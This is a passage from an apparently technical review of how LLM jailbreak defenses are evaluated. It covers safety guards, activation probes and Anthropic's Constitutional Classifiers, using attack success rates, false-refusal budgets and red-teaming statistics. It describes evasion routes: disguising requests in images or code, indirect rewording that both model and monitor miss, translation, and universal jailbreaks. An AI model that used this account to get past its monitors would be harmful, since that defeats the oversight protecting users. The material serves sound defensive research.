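Park and colleagues also rank the defenses with an overall score, the average of the reduction in ASR and a measure of how well the model kept its other abilities. On Qwen, the fine-tuned model that refused 98.5% of borderline prompts scored 58.7, against 58.8 for ASGuard. From these scores alone, the two would seem about equally good.

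Dang and colleagues compared TERM with seven other defenses on three models. TERM had both the lowest average ASR and the lowest refusal rate on harmless prompts on each model, so it was the only defense on the frontier. It also refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended models, so extra refusals can't explain its low ASR. Its lead was sometimes small. On Gemma-2, TERM's ASR was 10.7%, compared with 14.1% for AdaSteer, its closest rival, and TERM refused 38 of the 550 prompts in the two harmless sets, while AdaSteer refused 40.

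Dang and colleagues plot one dot per defense, which matters more for steering than for guards. In the earlier example, guard C kept its lead over guard D at every FPR between their two settings, but that isn't guaranteed for steering. If Dang and colleagues had run TERM with the 128-token setting, they would have reported 15.6% refusals on XSTest, and changing that one setting would have improved both measures. A rival at a similarly bad setting could look dominated only because nobody tuned it.

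In Dang and colleagues' sweeps, the settings they use for TERM gave the lowest refusal rate on XSTest, which provides half of the final refusal measure. TERM may therefore have had a selection advantage that its rivals lacked. In a fairer test, evaluators would try the same number of settings for every defense, choose among them on one set of prompts, and plot the chosen settings' results on another.

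### The frontier in *Blind, Not Weak*

Zhang and colleagues come closer to comparing whole curves. They studied jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request in another form, such as formal logic, code or text inside an image. They tested 30 configurations, combining five guards, two target models and three arrangements: the guard alone, the guard with the restating step, and the guard screening both versions of the request.

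They tried eleven attacks on each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. This represents an attacker who can choose the best method, and it gives much higher figures than averaging over attacks. Against the best single guard on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the combined ASR was 66%, while the average for a single attack was under 20%. They measured false refusals on 300 borderline prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, each sent once as text and once as an image.

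Each cell gives the ASR followed by the false refusal rate on Qwen. The undefended model had an ASR of 89% and refused 25.8% of the benign prompts.

| Guard | Alone | Restated request screened | Both versions screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77%, 48.2% | 68%, 62.3% | 43%, 83.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75%, 49.3% | 68%, 62.0% | 50%, 83.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84%, 65.2% | 71%, 59.2% | 63%, 84.7% |
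| Llama Guard 3 | 66%, 29.0% | 78%, 33.2% | 49%, 35.5% |
| ThinkGuard | 79%, 44.3% | 81%, 47.2% | 58%, 61.8% |

Counting the undefended model, only 4 of these 16 configurations are on the frontier: the undefended model, Llama Guard 3 alone, Llama Guard 3 with both versions screened, and WildGuard with both versions screened. The count is 4 of 18 when the paper includes two published defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested on an earlier set of benign prompts. On the other target model, InternVL3-8B, the counts are 4 of 16 and 6 of 18.

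To test whether badly chosen thresholds caused this pattern, Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold of each guard used alone on Qwen. They allowed a false refusal rate of up to 35%, about 9 points above the undefended model's.

| Guard | Refusals at default threshold | ASR at default threshold | Lowest ASR within the 35% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 29% | 68% | 57% |
| Qwen3Guard | 47% | 75% | 89% |
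| ThinkGuard | 47% | 77% | 89% |
| WildGuard | 48% | 76% | 89% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 70% | 85% | 89% |

For four of the five guards, the only threshold within the refusal budget blocks nothing. Llama Guard 3 had a poor default threshold, and changing it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 11 points while raising refusals by 2 points. No single guard got the ASR below 56%, even with refusals of up to 60%. One reason is that four of the guards can't process images. When an attack puts the whole request in an image, they receive only the harmless accompanying text, which no sensible threshold would flag.

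The sweep also separates guards that look alike at their default thresholds, where WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard all have ASRs of 75% to 77% and refuse 47% or 48% of benign prompts. With benign refusals limited to about 50%, the best thresholds give ASRs of 74% for WildGuard, 68% for Qwen3Guard and 65% for ThinkGuard. With only 100 harmful requests, the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but WildGuard's curve is clearly the flattest of the three.

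The sweep covers only guards working alone, so the configurations that stop the most attacks are still plotted as single points at default thresholds. WildGuard with both versions screened refuses 83.3% of benign prompts, and a higher threshold might reduce that greatly while giving up only part of the protection. Zhang and colleagues found no configuration with an ASR of 40% or less that refused under 70% of benign prompts. They limit this finding to the configurations they sampled, which is reasonable given the missing sweeps.

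The refusal rates show that these guards struggle to separate disguised attacks from harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Because the rates come from borderline prompts, they don't measure how often the guards would refuse ordinary users.

Small changes in the benign prompts can also change which configuration is best at a fixed budget. On the earlier prompts, Llama Guard 3 with both versions screened refused 33%, so it met a 35% budget with an ASR of 49%. On the later set, which balanced the ten subject categories, the same configuration refused 35.5%, just over the budget. The best configuration within the budget was then Llama Guard 3 alone, with an ASR of 66%. Reports of the best defense at one budget should therefore also show its neighbors on the frontier.

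New configurations can also move the frontier. SemanticSmooth answers several paraphrases of a request and takes a vote. When Zhang and colleagues added it behind WildGuard, with both versions screened, the ASR fell from 43% to 30% and refusals stayed at about 84%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they tested only one guard and one model, and the ASR of the original configuration ranged from 35% to 56% over three runs.

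## From detection rate to attack success of the whole system

A guard that catches 90% of attacks doesn't necessarily leave an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, because the model may refuse the attacks that the guard misses. The ASR therefore depends on which attacks the guard misses as well as on how many.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 attacks to a model with no guard. The model refuses 80 and answers the other 20 harmfully. The evaluator then runs three guards on the same attacks, all at the same false-positive rate (FPR).

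| Guard | Flags among the 80 refused attacks | Flags among the 20 answered attacks | True-positive rate (TPR) | ASR of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| F | 72 | 18 | 90% | 2% |
| G | 52 | 18 | 70% | 2% |

Guard E flags every attack that the model would refuse, but only half of those that it would answer, so 10 attacks get through. Guard F has the same TPR, but its errors are unrelated to the model's, so it flags 90% of each group and only 2 attacks get through. Guard G flags 20 fewer attacks than E, but the model is much safer with G.

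Let a be the share of attacks that the model answers harmfully without a guard, and let TPR_a be the share of those attacks that the guard flags. Then

ASR = a(1 − TPR_a).

The usual TPR also counts the attacks that the model refuses. If the guard flags a share TPR_r of those,

TPR = a·TPR_a + (1 − a)·TPR_r.

In the example a is 0.2, so four fifths of the weight in the TPR falls on attacks that can't affect the ASR.

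Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two layers of defense that judge the same input. Treating the model's own refusals as one layer, and writing m for the share of attacks that the guard misses, it becomes

ASR = a·m + ρ√(a(1 − a)·m(1 − m)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. Simply multiplying the failure rates assumes that ρ is zero and gives 2%. For guard E, ρ is 0.67, the highest value these rates allow, and the second term adds 8 points. An evaluator who knows only a and the overall TPR can say no more than that the ASR is between 0% and 10%.

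To measure TPR_a, the evaluator runs the attacks on the undefended model, then scores the guard on the ones the model answered harmfully. This works for any guard that passes requests on unchanged. For an output guard, TPR_a is the share of harmful answers it flags.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered only 3 of them harmfully without a guard. WildGuard flagged all 100, so its TPR of 100% lowered the ASR from 3% to 0%. When the researchers put the same words in an image, which WildGuard can't read, its TPR was 0%, but the ASR was still only 4%, against 6% with no guard. Pixtral-12B had an ASR of 60% on the image requests without a guard. A guard that reads images cut this to 2%, while two text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%. Reading images therefore lowered the ASR by about 4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and nearly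 60 points for Pixtral-12B.

We also can't tell how much the guard contributes by counting the system's refusals. On a third model, InternVL3-8B, the system refused 100 of the image requests with the image-reading guard, which had blocked 99 of them, and 91 with a text-only guard, which had blocked none.

### False refusals by the model and the guard

If the undefended model refuses a share r of benign requests, and the model and guard would both reject a share b, then

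false refusal rate = FPR + r − b.

If a guard flags 1% of benign requests and the model alone refuses 2%, the whole system refuses 3% if the two never reject the same request, and 2% if the model would have refused everything the guard flags.

Overlap between the guard's refusals and the model's therefore reduces both the false refusals the guard adds and the additional attacks it stops. A guard that copied the model's refusals exactly would add no false refusals and stop no additional attacks, but in the example above it would have a TPR of 80%. Its developer could make the guard look valuable by reporting that figure next to a low FPR.

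Two guards with the same FPR can also add different numbers of false refusals, depending on how many of the harmless prompts they block would have been refused by the model anyway. This hardly matters on ordinary traffic, because most models refuse few ordinary requests, but it does matter on borderline prompts. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues found that, without a guard, InternVL3-8B refused 59.8% of borderline prompts, compared with 25.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

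They also separated the guards' blocks from the models' refusals, prompt by prompt, with their restating step in place. In all ten combinations of guard and model, total refusals of benign prompts rose by less than the number the guard blocked. The model's own refusals fell by 4.5 to 41 points, because the guard blocked prompts that the model would otherwise have refused. A comparison of complete systems should therefore match the false refusal rate of the whole system. The guard's FPR understates that rate if the model also refuses requests that the guard passes, and it overstates how many refusals the guard adds if the guard blocks requests that the model would have refused anyway.

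### How far guards and models overlap

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne measured the overlap on attacks directly, using 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model reworded each request to produce indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. Two people checked a sample of 100 and judged the aim unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases.

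Karne then sent every version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne used the same seven monitors and thresholds as in the comparison of chat logs, with each threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts.

A classifier with a high TPR can add little protection when the model answers few of the requests anyway. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but the model answered only 12 of them, and Llama Guard 3 caught half of those 12. It therefore reduced the share of blunt requests that got an answer from 1.9% to 0.9%.

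The indirect requests are a harder test because the model answers more than half of them. The last two columns below come from the formulas above and count a request as a success if the model complied at least once in eight tries.

| Monitor | All 647 requests caught | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | ASR if errors were independent | Actual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 22% | 24% |
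| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 29% | 40% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 29% | 41% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 30% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 45% | 50% |

Without a monitor, the ASR is 53%. Every monitor catches refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 6.4 for Llama Guard 3, so every actual ASR is higher than the estimate that assumes independence. The gap is largest, at 11 or 12 points, for the three monitors that read the model's activations. The attention probe catches more requests than Qwen3Guard overall, 45% against 40%, but slightly fewer of the ones the model answers. Ranking the two by TPR at matched FPR therefore puts them in the wrong order for this model, though by a small margin.

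Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one, the text guards let through between 153 and 321, and the other monitors between 259 and 270. Changing the false-positive budget didn't remove the gap. Here are the numbers let through, out of 344, at four budgets:

| Monitor | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 5% FPR | 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 80 | 39 |
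| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 103 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 108 | 108 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 199 | 170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 294 | 272 |

For gpt-oss-safeguard, this sweep gives 162 at a 1% FPR, compared with 153 in the main results, probably because many of its verdicts change from run to run. Its realized FPRs at the two loosest settings were only 4.0% and 7.2%. At every FPR budget from 0.1% to 10%, each monitor caught refused indirect requests more often than answered ones. As the budget rose, the ratio of the two catch rates fell from an average of 3.5 to 1.7 for the text guards, and from 2.7 to 1.1 for WildGuard. A loose threshold therefore nearly closes the gap for WildGuard, but it also blocks one benign prompt in ten.

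Karne graded each answer against the original request to test whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that the model was right to answer. Two automatic graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, and two people who read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful. When Karne pooled the text guards' results, the ratio was above 1 in all eight categories of harm, from 1.13 to 1.88. This is evidence against another explanation, that the model answers the less serious kinds of request while the guards catch the more serious ones.

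The gap also appeared with Qwen3-32B as the protected model, though the ratios for indirect requests were smaller, from about 1.0 to 3.4. TPR_a has to be measured again for each model a guard protects.

Karne attributes this to models and guards both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Latent Guard computes a harm score from the model's activations and flags requests that score more than 2.1 standard deviations above the benign average. Indirect requests that the model refused averaged 3.1 standard deviations above that average, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard and the model were therefore relying on largely the same evidence when they failed.

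To test the explanation on a text guard, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording, without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. A shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is good evidence that bluntness drives the guard's verdicts, but it comes from one guard and one kind of intervention.

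### What Karne's rewordings leave untested

Karne's rewordings are ordinary ways of phrasing a request and were not optimized against the model or the monitors, so the ASRs in the table don't estimate what a determined attacker would achieve. The ranking could also change under optimized attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards around Vicuna-7B on plain harmful prompts and on fluent prompts optimized by a search algorithm. An activation probe blocked 89% of the plain prompts and none of the optimized ones, while a guard model blocked 98% and 96%, respectively.

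All seven of Karne's monitors also judge only the request, not the answer. An output guard might do better on indirect requests, because a harmful answer can be explicit even when the question is not. The requests were all single messages in English, so the results don't cover attacks spread over a conversation. Within those limits, the finding is fairly secure, because it held for two protected models and became stronger when Karne set the thresholds on the second benign pool.

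### One budget for several guards

Operators often run several guards and block a request if any one of them flags it. Two guards that each flag 1% of benign requests will together flag between 1% (if they flag the same requests) and 2% (if they flag no requests in common). Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, each at its own 1% threshold, and the pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of the WildChat pool. Such a pair refuses more benign requests than a single guard at 1%, so their false-refusal rates aren't matched.

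To hold a pair of guards to a 1% false-refusal budget on 10,000 benign prompts, the evaluator lets the pair flag 100 prompts. Each guard ranks the prompts from most to least suspicious, and the evaluator finds the largest k for which the two guards' top k prompts include no more than 100 different prompts. If the two lists have nothing in common, k is 50 and each guard runs at a 0.5% false-refusal rate. If the lists are identical, k is 100. Setting the thresholds to flag fewer prompts makes each guard miss more attacks, so the pair is worth running only if the guards make up for this by catching attacks that the other misses.

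In Karne's tests they mostly didn't. The best pair was gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard.

| Defense | FPR on WildChat | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, each guard at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, with a looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, either guard flags, shared budget | 1% | 163 |
| Best pair, average of the two guards' ranks | 1% | 133 |
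| All seven monitors, shared budget | 1% | 184 |

Most of the pair's apparent improvement comes from refusing more requests. The pair cuts leaks from 153 to 108, but gpt-oss-safeguard alone cuts them to 116 at the same FPR, which accounts for 37 of the 45 fewer leaks. At a total FPR of 1%, the best single monitor did at least as well as every pair that flags a request when either guard flags it.

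Overlapping errors are only part of the reason. If the two guards' misses had been unrelated, the best pair would still have let through about 149 requests at the shared budget, barely fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Tightening both thresholds to meet that budget cancels almost all the benefit of the second guard, even without overlap. The overlap adds about 14 more missed requests. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the guards missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

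Averaging the two guards' ranks let this pair beat the best single monitor, 133 against 153, but none of the other 20 pairs beat it. Because this is the best of 21 results, part of the gain may be luck. Karne tried only an equal split of the false-positive budget. Giving the stronger guard most of the budget might improve some pairs, but choosing the split requires attack data separate from the final test's. These results are weak evidence about ensembles of guards designed to work together, such as Anthropic's.

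The formulas and the shared budget assume that every layer judges the same request, but some layers alter it. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven defenses around Vicuna-7B, including a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that scrambles some characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the answers. They tested the stack on 100 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

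| System | Benign prompts refused | ASR under the search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B alone | 8% | 74% |
| With the guard model | 26% | 3% |
| With all seven defenses | 83% | 2% |

The full stack refuses more than three times as many benign prompts as the guard model alone, and its ASR is not measurably lower. Measuring the seven defenses one at a time would have underestimated the false refusals. Tested separately, the defenses refused 60 of the 100 benign prompts between them, while the full stack refused those 60 and another 23. If the seven had refused independently, they would have refused 81% between them. A likely reason for the extra refusals is that the system prompt and the scrambling interact, since both change what the model reads.

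The estimate of attack success was also too low. Stacked together, the six defenses other than the guard model had an ASR of 57%. The estimate, 47%, came from attacking each defense separately and counting the requests that got past all six. An evaluator should therefore measure both error rates on the assembled system and use the formulas to explain those rates.

### Matching the judge, the criterion and the number of tries

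Two systems with the same false refusal rate are not comparable if their evaluators count successful attacks differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how large the effect can be. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B uses a written rubric to judge whether each answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

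| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 selected answers to the translated requests, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone do harm.

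The choice of judge also affects how much a defense appears to lower the ASR. A guard that blocked every translated request would appear to lower it by 96 points under keyword matching but by less than 3 under the rubric. No judge in the study is consistently the strictest, since the ASR for the fictional scenarios is 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric.

If α is the true share of successful attacks, a judge that recognizes a share t of real successes and wrongly accepts a share e of failures will report

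measured ASR = t·α + e(1 − α).

Suppose t is 90% and e is 10%. A defense with a true ASR of 10% gets a measured ASR of 18%, and one with a true ASR of 20% gets 26%, so the order survives. But suppose the first defense makes the model ramble, and the judge accepts 20% of its failed attacks. Its measured ASR rises to 27%, and it now looks worse than the second. An evaluator can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers from each defense, estimating t and e separately for each, and solving for α:

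α = (measured ASR − e)/(t − e).

A language model acting as judge may also refuse to grade an answer. The judge that Alotaibi and Ahmed used declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly from attacks that had worked, so they sent these answers to a second judge. None were for the guard model under the search attack, since it had blocked nearly everything. Counting the missing grades as failed attacks would therefore have lowered the undefended model's ASR from 74% to 66% and reduced the guard model's advantage by 8 points.

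Comparisons also need to match the number of tries per request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the researchers gave Llama 2 the 50 harmful requests with no attack. After one try each, all three judges put the ASR at 0%. After 100 tries each, keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric judge 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%, though without a fixed definition of success. A defense with an ASR of 0% after one try may therefore be no safer than one with an ASR of 50% after 100 tries.

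Changing the number of answers allowed per request can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario had 32% with one answer. When the researchers allowed both up to five answers, the rewriting attack's ASR fell to 16% and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers ran each test once and do not claim statistical significance, but changes of 34 and 48 points on 50 requests are too large to be only sampling noise.

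Defenses can rank differently by average ASR than by the share of requests that at least one attack breaks, so the evaluator has to choose between these measures before seeing the results. When Zhang and colleagues had SemanticSmooth vote over ten paraphrases instead of five, its average ASR across eleven attacks fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of requests that at least one attack broke rose from 81% to 83%. These differences are tiny, and the two settings are probably about equally good.

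Every defense in a comparison also needs to be tested on the text an attacker would send. WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of disguised requests, but when Zhang and colleagues gave it the plain request behind each disguise, it blocked 98%, and the attack success rate fell from 25–48% to 1%. A deployed guard doesn't have access to the plain request, so a defense tested this way can't be compared with one given the disguised version.

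Even with the same judge and the same inputs, a fixed set of attacks may suit one defense better than another. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had an ASR of 3% against the search algorithm. Against a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts after each failure, the ASR was 19%, although that attack had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Allowing the same number of tries against every defense makes the comparison even, but it doesn't show how each would hold up against an attacker who chose a method to suit it.

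## Human red teaming of Constitutional Classifiers at matched thresholds

In human red teaming, an evaluator pays people to break a system, and they change their approach whenever it blocks them. This tests a defense against attackers who adapt to it, which a fixed set of attacks cannot do. The evaluator has to choose the guard's threshold before the work starts, because the red-teamers adapt their attacks to what the guard blocks at that threshold.

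Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run such tests on its Constitutional Classifiers. These guards are its own language models, fine-tuned on synthetic examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### The 44% prototype and the 0.38% version

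Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested three versions of the system, each in a different way.

| Version | Refusals on Claude.ai | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, CBRN | About 44% of traffic | 183 active red-teamers, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak found |
| Improved classifiers, CBRN | About 1.74% of traffic | Replay of a 10% sample of the prototype's red-team queries | ASR below the prototype's 0.5% |
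| Improved classifiers, chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than the model alone | Automated jailbreak prompts | ASR cut from 86% to 4.4% |

The thousands of hours of red teaming tested the prototype. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. They had ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. None of their 113 reports got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. One seemed to, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the infrastructure rather than the classifier, but a user of the complete system would still have received the text.

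The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness when they set its thresholds, and they call its refusal rates impractically high.

The 0.38% figure comes from later classifiers, trained from a smaller model and with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than for the model alone, a difference of 19 conversations. The figure is the increase in the whole system's refusals, so if the classifiers also flagged conversations that the model would have refused anyway, their own flag rate was higher than 0.38%.

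Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes the increase as not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a true increase. Classifiers around a model can only add refusals, so if the model's answers were the same in both measurements, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The true increase would then probably be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

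Sharma and colleagues tested this version only on automated attacks. They generated jailbreak prompts for ten chemical-weapons questions, including 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. They also set its thresholds by a budget. The system has one classifier for requests and one for answers, and they searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits on the complete system:

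- at most 0.5 points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5% refusals on single WildChat prompts
- at most 5 points of extra refusals on OR-Bench

This is a sound way to choose a threshold, and it includes a separate limit for borderline prompts. But it doesn't measure how well the system would perform against the people who attacked the prototype. The middle row of the table comes closest to measuring that, since it uses the prototype's constitution and its red-teamers' queries. However, those red-teamers never got to respond to the new classifiers, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the result may not be representative.

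Shortly afterwards, in February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by chemical-weapons classifiers. According to the post, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The post gives no refusal rate for the demo system, so the result can't be matched to the 0.38% figure.

The demo doesn't show that the prototype gained extra protection by refusing 44% of traffic, either. Sharma and colleagues estimate that red teamers spent 4,720 hours on the prototype, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the two systems were equally strong, a single discovery would occur in the demo nearly half of the time. The demo's participants also got quick feedback from an automated grader, which made the task easier.

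### Four systems and a 0.1% budget

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed a refusal rate on WildChat first and then let people attack. They compared four systems:

| System | Design | How they set the threshold | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for requests, one for answers | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
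| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | Larger classifier alone: 0.1% flags on WildChat | Claude Opus 4 |
| Production grade | An activation probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | No WildChat rate given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

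Only the last-generation system and the exchange classifier are strictly matched. The cascade refuses an exchange only if both of its classifiers flag it, so it can't refuse more of WildChat than the larger classifier alone, and it probably refuses slightly less. Cunningham and colleagues set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming. That classifier sends about 10% of traffic to the larger one. They could have lowered the larger classifier's threshold until the cascade refused 0.1% of WildChat, which might have caught a few more attacks.

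In the production-grade system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated similar combinations to 0.1% on WildChat in offline tests, but they don't report a WildChat rate for the system that people attacked.

The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high on a grading rubric as the answer from a model without safeguards. Because the four campaigns differed in size, the main measure is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

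| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused | Compute, relative to last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

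### Equal on WildChat, unequal in production

The last-generation system and the exchange classifier both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues took the production rates from the first week after each system's deployment, so the two systems saw different weeks of traffic and guarded different models. The gap could come from the classifiers, the users or both.

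The last-generation system refused nearly twice as much traffic as the exchange classifier, and red-teamers still found vulnerabilities in it at twice the rate, so the mismatch in refusal rates doesn't weaken the case for the exchange classifier. The production-grade system also refused less traffic than the last-generation system and had a lower vulnerability rate. It had fewer vulnerabilities per query than the exchange classifier but about 32% more refusals, so these figures can't rank the two.

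All four production figures are flag rates, so they include correct flags as well as false ones. At rates this low, the correct flags could be a meaningful share of the total. If one request in 10,000 were a real attack and the production-grade system caught 90% of these attacks, 90 of its 500 refusals per million requests would be correct.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the post that announced the 2026 paper, describes an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals across 5,000 conversations under a chemical-weapons classifier system. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that a CBRN system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score live traffic without affecting the answers. Counting by query instead of by conversation can itself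 make the rate much lower. For example, randomly flagging 0.05% of queries would flag about 0.25% of conversations with five queries each.

The thresholds also changed between the two papers. The 2025 limits allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations, and the 2026 limit was 0.1%. In the 2026 paper's table, a system of the 2025 design refuses 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like drop is from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about 32%. Much of the headline drop probably comes from the stricter limit and the different way of counting.

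The production-grade system refused more often than the exchange classifier and the cascade, which both had refusal rates below 0.04%. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute.

### How much 21 vulnerabilities can show

The production-grade system has the lowest rate of the four, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust. But the whole comparison is based on 21 vulnerabilities, and a conditional binomial test shows that chance could easily produce the differences.

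Take the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, which have 15 vulnerabilities between them. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of their 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the two were equally strong, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, and red-teamers would find about 3.7 there. They found 2. The chance of finding 2 or fewer is

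Σ C(15, j) × 0.245^j × 0.755^(15 − j), summed over j from 0 to 2,

which is about 0.25. The same calculation works for the other systems:

| System compared with the last generation | Expected if equally strong | Found | Chance of finding this few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 3.7 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.1 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Production grade | 3.1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| All three newer systems together | 12.4 | 8 | 0.045 |

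None of the individual comparisons is strong evidence of a difference. The 95% interval for the production-grade system's true vulnerability rate runs from under 1% to about 180% of the last generation's rate. The comparison with the cascade is even less informative, because if the two systems were equally strong, red-teamers would find at most one vulnerability in the production-grade system about half of the time.

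The three newer systems together do better, which is weak evidence that guards that read the answer alongside the request are harder to break. It is weak because the test is one-sided, and because it is easy to choose to pool the systems after seeing that they all have results in the same direction.

Successes are too rare for red teaming at this scale to settle such questions. If a new system had half the vulnerability rate of the last generation, an evaluator would need about 54 vulnerabilities across the two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level. At these rates, that would take roughly 1.9 million queries against each system, and all four campaigns together had 1.7 million.

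The test also assumes that vulnerabilities are independent, but they may not be. A red-teamer who finds one weakness can submit several variations of it, so the last generation's 13 vulnerabilities may come from fewer separate discoveries. The production-grade campaign had about 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, which suggests that many queries were scripted or repeated with small changes.

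The campaigns differed in other ways too. For the cascade and the production-grade system, Cunningham and colleagues:

- raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones
- replaced four of the eight questions
- gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading rubrics
- stopped charging queries against a limited credit

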